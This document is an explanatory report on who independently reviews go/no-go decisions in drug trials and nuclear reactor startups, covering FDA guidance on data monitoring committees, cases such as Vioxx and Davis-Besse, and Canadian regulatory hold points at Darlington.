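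These arguments are weaker when a trial has no control group. AdvaMed, the medical device makers' association, complained that the FDA's draft seems to overlook such trials, as RAPS reported. The draft does mention them briefly, suggesting that an independent group may still be the best judge of whether the conditions for a planned change have been met.

### What counts as independent

Under the FDA's test, DMC members are independent if they have no part in designing or running the trial outside their committee role. They should have no significant financial or other important connection to the sponsor or the trial's organizers, apart from their fee, and no relationship that could influence their judgment or appear to.

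The test is strict about members' work and investments, but it lets the sponsor choose and pay them. The FDA's model is clearest on the second and third of the five questions about independence, because outsiders review the data and a separate statistician prepares it, but it only partly settles the first.

The FDA gives four reasons for independence:

1. It keeps the sponsor's interests from influencing the committee.
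2. It makes the committee more objective, so the trial's conclusions are more likely to be valid.
3. It leaves the sponsor free to change the trial in response to outside information, because a sponsor that has not seen the results cannot be tailoring the change to them.
4. It may protect the sponsor, and so the trial, from a conflict of interest by keeping the sponsor fully blinded.

Only the first is mainly about resisting the sponsor. The other three also benefit a sponsor that wants regulators and doctors to believe its results. This may help explain why companies accept DMCs even though the law rarely requires them.

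The people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that develop drugs for it, and the FDA warns that a narrow definition of independence could exclude them. The agency would let investigators and the sponsor's representatives contribute what they know, but would limit what they see, which sessions they attend and what they discuss. The supply of experienced members is also a concern. In May 2026 the Society for Clinical Trials held a panel on developing the next generation of experts, according to its *Data Monitoring Committees* (2026).

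Ellenberg describes ties that are harder to judge, such as owning a little of the company's stock, giving paid talks for it, or running another trial of its product. Sponsors often, but not always, exclude people with these ties. Some critics want an independent public body to choose the members instead. Ellenberg doubts that one organization could find suitable experts for every industry trial. She suggests that the FDA, or an ethics committee responsible for all of a trial's sites, could reject candidates who are too close to the sponsor. The FDA already vets its own advisory committees this way, but it would need more staff to do the same for DMCs.

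That seems the more practical reform. Sponsors could still look for specialists, but someone else would decide whether those specialists were independent enough. It would not help if a member had undisclosed ties or formed new ones after being appointed.

A member may also depend on the sponsor for legal defense after the trial ends, because sponsors have often agreed to cover members' legal costs if an injured participant sues the committee. Ellenberg points out that the sponsor's lawyers would then defend the members while owing their first duty to the sponsor. Individual insurance would be better, but insurers have little information about the risk because the known cases ended in confidential settlements.

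### What the current guidelines say

The FDA's newer guidance on DMCs is apparently still a draft. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a company blog post from July 2026, described it as neither final nor in effect. The 2006 version remains in place until the FDA finishes the new one. Neither version binds sponsors, and the word "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation.

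ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to EMA. Its definition of a data monitoring committee, which ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)* reproduces, makes the committee optional and gives it only an advisory role.

E20 is stricter about access to results, but it applies mainly to late-stage trials with planned changes. It strongly recommends that only the DMC and a separate statistical group see unblinded interim results. A sponsor that wants an exception needs a compelling reason and should record who saw what. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA published it for comment that September. ICH did not announce a final version at its June 2026 meeting, judging by the account in *ICH adopts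 GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### What happens when the committee says stop

The FDA states that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to end a trial. Under the FDA's E20 draft, a committee that recommends stopping early may give the sponsor the key safety and effectiveness results to inform that decision.

Under E20, by contrast, the sponsor should be able to carry out the committee's recommendations on other planned changes without seeing the results. For example, if a trial starts with two doses and plans to drop one partway through, the committee compares them and recommends which to keep. This is formally still advice, but in practice the sponsor has little basis for rejecting it. The committee therefore has more influence over which dose continues than over whether the trial does.

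A sponsor that rejects a recommendation to stop also answers to the FDA, which can order a halt, and to ethics committees, which can withdraw their approval. If the recommendation concerns serious and unexpected side effects, the sponsor must investigate, and must report them if it finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. The FDA recommends that sponsors disclose every safety-related recommendation, even one about milder effects. Ethics committees should also receive significant new information, including DMC recommendations.

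Nearly all of these warnings pass through the sponsor or the investigators. The ethics committee generally sees only blinded data, so it cannot discover the problem by itself. Under the FDA's draft guidance, if the agency wants to speak to a DMC about safety findings from another trial, it asks the sponsor to arrange the conversation. If the sponsor suppresses a DMC's advice, the DMC could threaten to resign or go public, but it has no routine way to appeal to the regulator.

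The criteria for stopping are another possible source of conflict. Most are guidelines, so a committee may let a trial continue past the threshold for success if, for example, an unexpected safety problem has appeared. Ellenberg thinks the committee should otherwise follow the criteria it accepted. Members who would not believe a result at the agreed threshold should have asked for a stricter one at the start. Following the agreed criteria restrains the committee as well as the sponsor, since independent members may also bias a trial if they can move the threshold after seeing the data.

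### When the sponsor is in the room

Government sponsors, like companies, can put pressure on committees. Ellenberg describes this happening in the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large American trials that included hormone treatment after menopause. Staff of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the trials, could see the interim results and took full part in the monitoring sessions. The institute refused to let the committee discuss its recommendations without those staff present, and at times pressed it over what to recommend.

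The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, is the successor to the institute that received the Greenberg report. A 2009 paper on its procedures described how the institute worked with committees to revise recommendations it disliked until it could accept them. Ellenberg argued that such pressure undermines the idea of independent advice, particularly when committee members rely on NIH for their own research grants.

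The committee members were outsiders, but their sponsor could watch them deliberate and might later influence their funding. Checking whether members owned company stock would not have revealed this problem. NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute responded to such concerns by excluding staff with a scientific role in a trial from that trial's interim monitoring. By 2012 the heart institute had also changed its policy to let committees meet privately, and it seemed to be limiting its staff's access to confidential results.

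### VIGOR and the chair's ties to Merck

Merck's VIGOR trial compared its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial showed, as Merck had hoped, that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems. But in late 1999, the monitoring committee saw more deaths and cardiovascular problems among the people taking rofecoxib. The committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of the cardiovascular events. In the results published in 2000, 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had suffered a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

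Continuing the trial was not obviously wrong, because rofecoxib had a real benefit and Merck argued that naproxen might have been protecting people's hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle whether Merck was right. But when a decision is this close, readers have to trust the judgment of the people who made it, and the committee's chair turned out to have financial ties to Merck. Ellenberg, who discusses the episode without naming the trial, calls the ties "nontrivial." Nobody can prove whether the chair was less rigorous than he should have been, but she notes that the discovery of his ties surely led many people to suspect it.

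VIGOR is therefore relevant to the first question, who appoints and pays the reviewers, but it does not show that a chair without a conflict of interest would have stopped the trial. Rofecoxib stayed on the market until September 2004, when the board monitoring a later trial recommended stopping the trial because of cardiovascular risk. That board could also only advise, but its trial had a placebo group. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide.

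### The leak from Orexigen's LIGHT trial

Orexigen enrolled about 8,900 people in the LIGHT trial to test whether its weight-loss drug Contrave raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014, relying partly on an analysis done after a quarter of the planned events had occurred. That analysis had only to rule out a doubling of the risk. The trial was supposed to continue, with its results kept confidential, until it could rule out a smaller increase.

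In March 2015 Orexigen disclosed the interim results in a securities filing that described a new patent. There had been 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo, which made Contrave appear to protect the heart. The later data looked very different:

| Period | Events on Contrave | Events on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first analysis | 35 | 59 |
| Between the first and second analyses | 55 | 43 |
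| Total at about half the planned events | 90 | 102 |

In the second period, more events occurred on the drug than on placebo. The combined figures no longer showed a clear benefit and were compatible with a modest increase in risk. Investors and doctors had seen an early result that did not last, which confidentiality is meant to prevent.

After the disclosure, the academic researchers leading the trial recommended ending it, and Orexigen agreed. The trial never reached the number of events it needed. Of the five questions, the fourth comes closest to the problem, because confidentiality depended on the sponsor keeping its word. Orexigen legitimately had the data for its FDA application, but no independent reviewer could stop it from publishing them, so choosing committee members carefully would not have helped.

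### The dispute over AstraZeneca's vaccine

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease, based on an interim analysis of its large US trial. Shortly after midnight, NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said publicly that the trial's monitoring board had raised concerns about the announcement with both the institute and the company. The board believed AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and so given an incomplete view of the vaccine's effectiveness.

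Two days later the company published a fuller analysis, based on 190 cases of illness instead of 141, which put effectiveness at 76%. This differed from the earlier figure by only three percentage points, and the vaccine worked well by either figure. The public quarrel may have damaged confidence more than the change in the figure did.

The answer to the first question explains much of what happened. The government had appointed the board to oversee several federally supported vaccine trials, so its members could take their concern to an institution other than the company. The board had no power to block the press release, but the institute could contradict it within a day. A board that answered only to the company would have had to persuade the company to correct itself. However, the disagreement was about how to present a success, and no participant was in danger, so the case is weak evidence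 on whether a board could win a dispute over stopping a trial.

### What nobody has counted

A few well-known disputes cannot show how often sponsors pressure committees or reject their advice. In 2013, the Inspector General of the US health department studied the boards in NIH trials and concluded that they were generally meeting NIH's guidance, though they faced some problems. This is reassuring about procedure but reveals less about independence, since some NIH institutes had let their staff sit in on closed discussions. Ellenberg also mentions a large British study that described committees' practices in detail.

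No reliable figure seems to exist for how often sponsors overrule a recommendation to stop. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American trial registry, can't be used to calculate one because it has only an optional yes-or-no field for whether a trial has a DMC. Minutes of closed sessions stay confidential during the trial, and members involved in lawsuits have settled on terms that prevent them from talking.

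A survey of members would help, but it would need to be large because most reviews end with a recommendation to continue without changes, and these don't show whether the sponsor would agree to stop. Even if sponsors rejected 14% of recommendations to stop, a survey that found 20 such recommendations would show that all 20 were accepted about one time in twenty. The count would also omit cases in which members gave in to pressure before making a formal recommendation.

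The FDA is in the best position to find out how often sponsors reject committees' recommendations and how long they take to carry out the ones they accept. It can request a committee's closed minutes and interim data once a trial is over, and it already asks sponsors to report safety-related recommendations. It could compare those records with what the sponsors then did.

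## Who in the nuclear industry reviews test results before power is raised?

At a US plant, the plant manager usually decides whether a new reactor may go to the next power level, after the plant operations review committee (PORC) reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Nearly everyone involved works for the operator or for a company that designed or built the plant. The NRC inspects their work but, unlike the French regulator at Flamanville 3, does not normally have to agree to each increase.

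### The layers of review

Operators describe these arrangements in the safety analysis reports they file with the NRC. Perry in Ohio, Waterford 3 in Louisiana and Millstone 3 in Connecticut, which all started up in the 1980s, had much the same layers of review.

A test group runs the tests and checks the results first. Perry's safety report describes a group of the operator's employees and consultants, under a director in the plant's technical department. A manager from General Electric, which supplied the reactor, advised the group. The people who run tests are often responsible for the schedule too. Waterford's safety report lists a startup engineer's duties before fuel loading, which include evaluating test results and expediting the tests to keep the project on schedule.

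A joint test group brings in the companies that designed and supplied the plant. According to Millstone Power Station (2023), Millstone's group included the operator's startup department, the engineering firm Stone & Webster and the reactor vendor, Westinghouse. It met at least once a month, and more often when the work required. At Waterford, the group's chairman decided whether enough members were present for a quorum, and the operator's startup manager decided when the design companies needed to be represented. Perry had a similar committee with five voting members, one from General Electric. Representatives of quality assurance and licensing attended without a vote, although they had less reason to hurry than the people running the tests.

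Joint test groups do most of their work before fuel loading. According to the South Texas plant's safety report, the group's members recommended whether to accept the results of these tests, and the chairman approved the results. At Waterford, the group also advised the PORC on later tests.

The next layer of review is the PORC. Perry's committee began work before fuel loading and continued after startup. It made a recommendation on fuel loading and on every major step after that.

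Operators also have an offsite safety review board at company headquarters. The 1976 edition of the industry standard for these reviews, ANSI N18.7 (later renumbered ANS-3.2), requires a standing committee to have at least five members, with no more than a minority from the plant's own staff. After initial operation, the committee may meet as rarely as twice a year. The board considers violations, significant events, and changes or tests that raise new safety questions. It does not normally approve each plateau, and it may never review the results of a particular test. NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections*, a procedure for a newer Westinghouse reactor, has inspectors check the offsite committee's comments only if that committee has audited the test.

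| Body | Members | Quorum | What it reviews | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | Operator's engineers and consultants | None, since it is not a committee | Each test, as it happens | Plant's technical managers |
| Joint test group | Operator, designer and reactor vendor | Chairman's decision at Waterford | Procedures and results, mostly before fuel loading | Startup manager or superintendent |
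| PORC | Plant's supervisors and managers | Typically the chair and four members | Procedures, and results at each plateau | Plant manager |
| Offsite board | Mostly people from outside the plant's staff | A majority under the 1976 standard | Serious safety questions, violations and events | Senior company management |

### Following one plateau

At Perry, engineers wrote the acceptance criteria into the procedure before the test, drawing on specifications from General Electric and other designers. The test group reviewed the draft, the PORC recommended it and the plant's managers approved it. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.68, the 2013 guidance on startup testing, recommends that the criteria allow for the uncertainties in the accident calculations. It also recommends that the main design companies help set the criteria and that the NRC receive the approved procedures about 60 days before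 the operator uses them.

A test director then ran the test once the supervisor in the control room agreed. As at South Texas, the shift supervisor at Waterford could stop any test that threatened safety.

Millstone Power Station has the most detailed rules for a test that goes wrong. If a step fails, for example because an instrument has broken, the test supervisor and the shift supervisor decide whether the rest of the test can continue. The test supervisor files a deficiency report and, if nobody can fix the problem before the test ends, writes the report's number beside the step and signs it off. Afterward, the test supervisor compares the data with the acceptance criteria and lists everything that falls outside them.

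A major change to a test, meaning a change to the acceptance criteria or a significant change to the scope or method, needs the same approvals as the original procedure before anyone carries it out. The two supervisors can make smaller changes themselves but must get written approval within 14 days. If either supervisor considers a change major, both must treat it as major.

At Perry, the test director sent the results to the test group's supervisor, and also to General Electric's site manager if they concerned systems the company had supplied. The PORC reviewed them next. When all the results for a plateau were satisfactory, the director of the test program recommended raising power. The PORC then made its own recommendation, and the plant's managers gave the final approval. Millstone also required an evaluation by at least one person from outside the department that had run the test.

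Regulatory Guide 1.68 lets the operator choose who approves the results at each hold point, and none of them has to come from outside the company. Before confirming that testing can proceed, the test team should consider the plant's stability, radiation doses to workers and the public, and any unexpected behavior in the core. The guide is not binding unless it becomes part of a plant's license conditions, so operators may otherwise meet the underlying regulations in another way. The 2013 version is the latest in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, but NRC staff have decided to revise the guide.

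Missing an acceptance criterion does not necessarily stop the increase in power. Under the guide, the operator should use its startup report to justify accepting any system that did not perform as its designers predicted. Acceptance criteria are therefore more flexible than the stopping rules in a drug trial, and much depends on who judges the justification.

NRC inspectors check a sample of these judgments. For the newer Westinghouse reactor, they select at least four startup tests per unit, spend about 80 hours on each and do their own technical analysis of the results. They do not ask the operator to delay a test until they can attend.

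### Does the PORC decide or advise?

The PORC's formal role is advisory. At both Perry and Waterford, it reviewed the results at each plateau and the plant's managers approved them. The NRC's model technical specifications from that period, which operators adapted for their licenses, required the committee to notify a senior company executive and the offsite board in writing within 24 hours if it disagreed with the plant manager, but left the plant manager to resolve the disagreement.

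Millstone's PORC had a somewhat stronger position. It advised the unit's superintendent, but it also had to accept the results of each test before he could give final acceptance. The startup supervisor and the superintendent took responsibility for a test procedure by signing its cover sheet. For the joint test group and the PORC, the sheet recorded only the number of the meeting at which each had approved the test.

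The superintendent also chaired both committees, so a supervisor who thought the reactor was not ready would have had to say so to the person who wanted the startup to succeed and would make the final decision. The arrangement gave the superintendent a full account of the engineers' views, but it provided little protection if he was wrong.

Several layers of review also add less protection than they seem to when the reviewers rely on the same record. Suppose each of four reviewers would miss a fault one time in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, a fault would get past all four once in 625 times. But if the test engineer failed to record the fault and the other reviewers relied on that record, it would get past all four. British inspectors found the same weakness in the data behind dose increases.

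### Reviewers from other companies and countries

Operators can also invite outside reviewers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run the world's nuclear plants, conducts a pre-startup review of new units. The IAEA sends a similar mission if the country requests one. *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guide for plant managers by the WANO-sponsored New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group, describes both.

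The WANO team typically arrives one or two months before the first fuel loading, after tests that bring the plant to operating temperature without a nuclear reaction. The IAEA's mission ideally takes place in the six months before fuel loading. Both teams include experienced people from other plants and usually spend a few weeks on site, studying documents, interviewing staff and watching people work. WANO's reviewers also observe operating crews in a simulator.

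Neither team can forbid a startup. WANO reports "areas for improvement," and the IAEA makes recommendations and suggestions. If a team finds a serious threat to nuclear safety, the guide advises the company to correct it before fuel loading or before the first chain reaction, depending on the problem. Management sets the deadline and fixes the problem. Follow-up visits are possible, but the guide gives the reviewers no way to delay startup until the company has acted.

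The reviewers rely on professional pressure instead. WANO's members must accept its reviews, and the team presents its findings to the company's chief executives, who may not have heard them from their own staff. This pressure is mostly private, since a regulator sees WANO's findings only if the operator shares them. The IAEA keeps a database of findings from missions whose reports are no longer restricted, and gives access on request.

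An operator can make WANO's review one of its own conditions for proceeding. Vogtle 3&4's *Path to Operations* (2020), a flyer from the project that built two reactors in Georgia, listed successful completion of the review among the steps before fuel loading at Unit 3. The other steps were management's sign-off and a letter to the NRC confirming that the required inspections and tests were complete.

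These reviews come too early to replace a decision at each plateau. The teams can judge whether the staff, procedures and equipment are ready, but they cannot yet see how the reactor performs at power. The teams also depend on the plant for much of their information. The plant sends them documents and a self-assessment, and one of its senior employees joins the team full time. That employee helps the team avoid factual mistakes, but is also expected to challenge its conclusions.

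### Davis-Besse: years of missed signs

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been operating for more than two decades when its internal reviews failed, and the whole industry noticed. The plant had to restart after every refueling outage, so its managers repeatedly had to decide whether the reactor was fit to return to power.

On March 7, 2002, during an outage, the company discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor vessel head, a steel lid about six inches thick. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the head and corroded the surrounding steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only a thin layer of stainless steel had kept the corrosion from going right through. The GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident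 of 1979 (GAO, 2004).

*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, describes many earlier signs of the corrosion, including filters clogged with boric acid and particles of corroded metal, deposits on air cooler fins, and large deposits on the head itself. NRC inspectors found evidence of corrosion from 1998 or earlier and concluded that the company had missed several chances to identify it, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

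The plant had a program for finding and cleaning up boric acid, but the NRC's inspection team concluded that the staff had not carried it out effectively. Maintenance and corrective work had repeatedly failed to deal with the signs. This may help explain why the review committees did not intervene. A clogged filter and a dirty cooler can look like unrelated maintenance jobs, and a committee that hears about them separately has little reason to suspect the reactor vessel. But the deposits on the vessel head were reason for concern even without that connection.

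The company's investigators first concentrated on the technical failure and concluded in *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002) that inadequate inspection had kept the company from detecting the leaks early. Five of the seven company employees on the team worked at Davis-Besse, judging by the list in FENOC's *Root Cause Analysis Report*. A member of the company's nuclear review board and a representative of the industry's own institute helped assess management's decisions. The board was supposed to oversee the plant independently, so its member was helping to explain a failure that the board had not prevented.

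A second company team, made up mostly of outside consultants and people from other plants, was more critical of management. It concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to meet regulatory requirements. If managers at a plant share the same priorities, a committee of those managers will probably share them too, which may explain why the committees had not been enough. The two teams had different assignments, so the contrast between their findings does not prove that outsiders were more candid.

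The NRC missed the problem as well. During the 2000 outage, its resident inspector saw a picture, reproduced by GAO, of rust and boric acid on the head. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC staff prepared an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by December 31 for an inspection. The company objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 16, 2002.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage could have been prevented. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, lists the task force's three reasons: the NRC, the owner and the industry had not learned enough from earlier experience at other plants; the owner had not made sure that safety issues received proper attention; and the NRC had not combined the information it already had. Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse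 Lessons Learned Task Force*.

The NRC also took control of the restart. Its letter of March 13, 2002, cited in FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), required the company to find the cause and obtain the agency's approval to restart, among other things. An oversight panel of NRC staff then tracked the company's progress against a restart checklist. As part of its restart plan, the company commissioned an outside evaluation of how its staff treated safety, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003).

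The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery. It also ordered annual outside assessments for the next five years, covering operations, engineering, the correction of faults and safety culture. After earlier outages, the plant's managers had restarted it on their own judgment, but this time they could only say that they were ready and wait for the NRC's approval.

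### Watts Bar: a change the committee never saw

In November 2015, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was restarting Unit 1 of its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee after a maintenance outage. Managers went ahead with part of the startup despite the operators' doubts, and the PORC had no chance to object.

The startup procedure required the crew to raise the cooling water to between 135 and 160°F before going on. On November 9, a manager had the wording changed so that the crew only had to begin heating the water toward that range. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, this allowed operators to continue before the water had reached the required temperature, but the change did not need to go to the PORC because the manager treated it as minor. The same manager requested the change, acted as its independent reviewer and gave the final approval.

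Two days later, the usual system for draining excess water from the reactor's cooling circuit was out of service. The center coordinating the outage wanted to keep to the schedule and urged the shift manager to continue heating the reactor, using a smaller backup drain. Operators told him the backup would not work and that continuing was a bad idea. He told them to proceed, though he later said in interviews that he had also suspected it would not work.

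They were right about the drain. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling circuit, rose uncontrollably from about 45% to 79% in 80 minutes. The operators regained control by bringing another drain line back into service, but did not follow the written sequence. Nobody recorded the loss of control in the operating log.

In December 2015, the shift manager told NRC investigators that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision. In his emails, however, he called it a senior management decision and said he had been talked into it.

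The problem went beyond one shift. NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020) cites numerous operators who said senior managers expected the control room to show that a scheduled operation was unsafe or prohibited by procedure before stopping or delaying it. This reversed the burden of proof, since under the plant's own rules, operators were supposed to stop when they were unsure. The NRC attributed the weakness directly to the site vice president and the plant manager. It had already warned TVA in March 2016 that operators feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

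TVA admitted that its staff had not acted conservatively, according to an NRC summary. But TVA argued that the rule about stopping when unsure was a general principle, which the NRC could not enforce. The NRC disagreed and upheld that violation, though without a fine.

The case narrowed over time. In March 2020 the NRC listed 12 apparent violations, and in November it cited five and proposed fines of $903,471. After TVA replied, the agency decided it lacked the evidence to call the procedure change or the operators' departure from the written sequence deliberate misconduct. It upheld all five violations and kept a fine of $303,471 for the shift manager's inaccurate account, which TVA did not contest. The startup caused no harm, though the NRC believed the consequences could have been significant in other circumstances.

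The change in wording is relevant to the fifth question about independence, which is who may change the criteria. A review committee has little control over a procedure if a manager can decide that a change is too small to need the committee's review. Millstone's rule, which let either of two supervisors insist on full review, would have given some protection, but only if the second supervisor felt free to disagree.

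### The argument for insiders

A plant's own people are still useful reviewers of its test results. They know how each system behaves and what went wrong in earlier tests, so they can often tell a broken instrument from a real fault in the reactor. The vendor's engineers also know which of the designers' predictions are least certain. Regulatory Guide 1.68 recommends that the plant's operating and technical staff help develop the tests and evaluate the results.

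Insiders can also review results sooner. A PORC's members work at the plant and can meet within hours, even at night if a test produces an unexpected result. An offsite board may not meet for months, and an operator is supposed to request a WANO review 18 to 24 months in advance.

Delay can matter because startup testing is short. According to the guide, operators have typically allowed at least three months for it. Waterford planned plateaus at 20, 50, 80 and 100% power, which meant three decisions to go higher. If an outside body took two weeks over each decision, it would add six weeks, or almost half the length of a three-month program. If it took two days, as the cancer center in San Francisco does for dose increases, it would add less than a week, but the reviewers would need to know the plant before the results arrived.

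Insiders' knowledge of a plant is a stronger argument for consulting them than for giving them the final decision. At Watts Bar, the control room operators understood the plant well enough to see that the plan was unlikely to work, but other insiders, who had a schedule to keep, overrode them. An outside reviewer would not have needed to know more than the operators, only to hear their doubts and have the power to stop the heat-up until someone had resolved them.

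## What does a regulator's hold point require, and how independent is the regulator?

A regulator's hold point requires the operator to stop, show that specified work is complete, and wait for written consent before going further. In Canada and France, regulators have often given that consent within days of the request, because their staff had done most of the checking beforehand. Unlike a plant's own review committee, a regulator does not answer to the operator. But the government appoints its leaders and can change the laws it works under.

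### Canada's four hold points

The Darlington plant in Ontario has four reactors. Its operator, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), rebuilt all four between 2016 and 2026, replacing the main parts of each core. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) lists the four points at which a rebuilt reactor must wait for approval in CNSC's *Regulatory hold points for facility refurbishments*:

1. before the operator loads fuel
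2. before it removes the guaranteed shutdown state, in which safeguards such as neutron-absorbing material keep the reactor from starting
3. before the reactor exceeds 1% of full power
4. before it exceeds 35%

Each hold point comes just before a new or larger hazard. Loading fuel puts nuclear material in the core, and leaving the shutdown state makes a chain reaction possible. Raising power above 1% and then 35% of full power increases the heat the cooling systems must remove.

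After the fourth hold point, OPG needs no further consent to reach full power. It only has to document afterward what it did between 35% and 100% power. France's last hold point at Flamanville 3 came at 80% power.

OPG also sets at least nine hold points of its own for each restart, some of which coincide with the regulator's. In OPG's *Darlington NGS Community Advisory Council* (2026), the minutes of a meeting with local residents, the plant's head reported that Unit 4 had cleared the company's fifth hold point and the regulator's second on the same day. At that point the construction project formally handed the reactor back to the plant's operating staff.

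### What the operator files

For each rebuilt reactor, CNSC and OPG staff write a return-to-service protocol long before OPG asks to pass a hold point. The protocol sets out what OPG must finish before each hold point and when it must submit the evidence. CNSC (2019), a staff presentation, describes this process for Unit 2, the first reactor OPG rebuilt.

To meet the prerequisites, OPG has to install and test the equipment and complete the safety analyses. It also needs enough qualified staff, completed training and validated operating procedures, so a reactor whose equipment is ready could fail to qualify if too few people were ready to run it.

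The main submission is called a completion assurance document. OPG sends a first version before the date it hopes to pass the hold point, then supplies evidence as it completes each piece of work. The final version confirms that the work is done and lists any open items. Submitting evidence in stages gives CNSC staff time to raise objections while OPG can still act on them.

Some of the prerequisites are safety improvements that OPG promised when it applied to rebuild the plant. OPG made 627 such commitments for the whole of Darlington and had to complete 72 of them before restarting Unit 2. By January 2019, almost a year before the planned restart, it had completed 38 of the 72.

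### Who reviews the file and who signs

CNSC inspectors work at the plant. CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart* explains that they carry out inspections and technical reviews with specialists in Ottawa, and that staff use the results to make a recommendation on each hold point. For Unit 2, staff planned to make that recommendation at least seven working days before OPG's target date.

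The final decision legally belongs to the Commission, a tribunal of appointed members, but it has delegated that decision to CNSC staff. In CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2025), which renewed Darlington's license for 20 years, the Commission named three posts whose holders may give consent. The most senior is the executive vice-president and chief regulatory operations officer, and the most junior is the director of the division that oversees Darlington.

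Delegation speeds up the decision but moves it out of public view. Before renewing the license, three commissioners held a public hearing in two parts and considered submissions from 79 intervenors, including First Nations, unions, companies and critics of nuclear power. There is no hearing before a reactor passes a hold point, and the public learns the outcome from a letter, usually a page long, that refers to the staff's assessment without including it.

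### Was three days enough?

Ramzi Jammal, who held the most senior of the three posts, signed all four consents for Unit 4. The dates in the table come from his *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (2025) and his 2026 letters on *Regulatory Hold Point 2*, *Regulatory Hold Point 3* and *Regulatory Hold Point 4*.

| Darlington Unit 4 | OPG's request | CNSC's consent | Days between |
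|---|---|---|---|
| Load fuel | August 22, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | 6 |
| Leave the guaranteed shutdown state | January 17, 2026 | January 19, 2026 | 2 |
| Exceed 1% power | February 12, 2026 | February 16, 2026 | 4 |
| Exceed 35% power | March 4, 2026 | March 7, 2026 | 3 |

OPG waited for a total of 15 of the 197 days between the first request and the last consent. The final consent came on a Saturday. According to OPG (2026), the reactor was supplying the grid and had reached high power by March 12.

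The letters for Unit 2 show that CNSC staff finished their assessments before OPG made its formal requests, so they did not have to check a rebuilt reactor from scratch in three days. Jammal's *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1* (2019) shows that staff completed their assessment for fuel loading on October 21, 2019, two weeks before OPG's request of November 4. Jammal gave consent the day after the request. For the second point, he cites an assessment dated March 26, 2020, and a request dated April 3. Jammal's *CNSC authorizes removal of Regulatory Hold Point 4 for Darlington Unit 2* (2020) shows that the assessment for the 35% point preceded the request by four days.

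For Unit 2, the formal request came near the end of the review. By February 2019, CNSC staff had completed 23 inspections focused on the refurbishment. They estimated the total effort of checking the project at about 4,500 person-days, or roughly 20 years of work for one person. They may have needed less effort for Unit 4, since they had already overseen three similar projects.

At all four hold points for Unit 4, the staff's assessment has the same date as Jammal's consent, so the dates don't show the seven working days planned for Unit 2. The staff may have shared drafts with him earlier and dated the final version on the last day. If they didn't share drafts, he had only hours to question their recommendation.

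A long wait doesn't prove closer scrutiny either. Bruce Power, which runs another Ontario plant, asked on March 16, 2026, to take its rebuilt Unit 3 above 35% power. Jammal agreed on June 2, 78 days later, according to *CNSC letter to Bruce Power regarding regulatory hold point 4* (2026). The length of the wait depends heavily on whether an operator files early, while it still has tests to finish, or only once everything is ready.

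Formal refusals should also be rare under this procedure, because staff can tell the operator what is missing before it files. A better test of the hold points is whether they delay or change anything. In September 2025, CNSC staff expected Unit 4 to pass its second hold point on December 10, according to CNSC's *Status Report on Power Reactors* (2025). OPG did not file the request until January 17. The step came almost six weeks late without any refusal, but it is unclear from the dates whether the regulator's demands or OPG's own work caused the delay.

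Unit 1 provides clearer evidence. CNSC staff added a requirement for closer oversight of the restart and of the unit's readiness before it could exceed 35% power in November 2024. Jammal's *Darlington NGS* records that OPG had to satisfy the staff on this point before it received consent.

### Work postponed past the last hold point

OPG had not finished everything when Unit 4 reached the 1% hold point. In emails dated February 12, 14 and 15, it listed items it wanted to postpone, some of them in bulk. Jammal consented on February 16.

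Jammal attached a special condition because of what he called the "large number of items being deferred." CNSC staff had accepted that deferring them would not appreciably increase the risk of operating the plant. But OPG had put off many of the items until after the 35% mark, the last point at which it needed consent. He therefore required OPG to report when it completed them and to set firm dates for any work left until after the refurbishment.

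The condition kept the unfinished work on record, but it was weaker than a hold point, where the reactor waits until the operator has done the work. Once Unit 4 had passed 35%, CNSC would have had to intervene against a running reactor if the operator missed the deadline. It had the legal power to do so, since it can amend, suspend or revoke a license at any time, but that is a much bigger step than withholding a signature.

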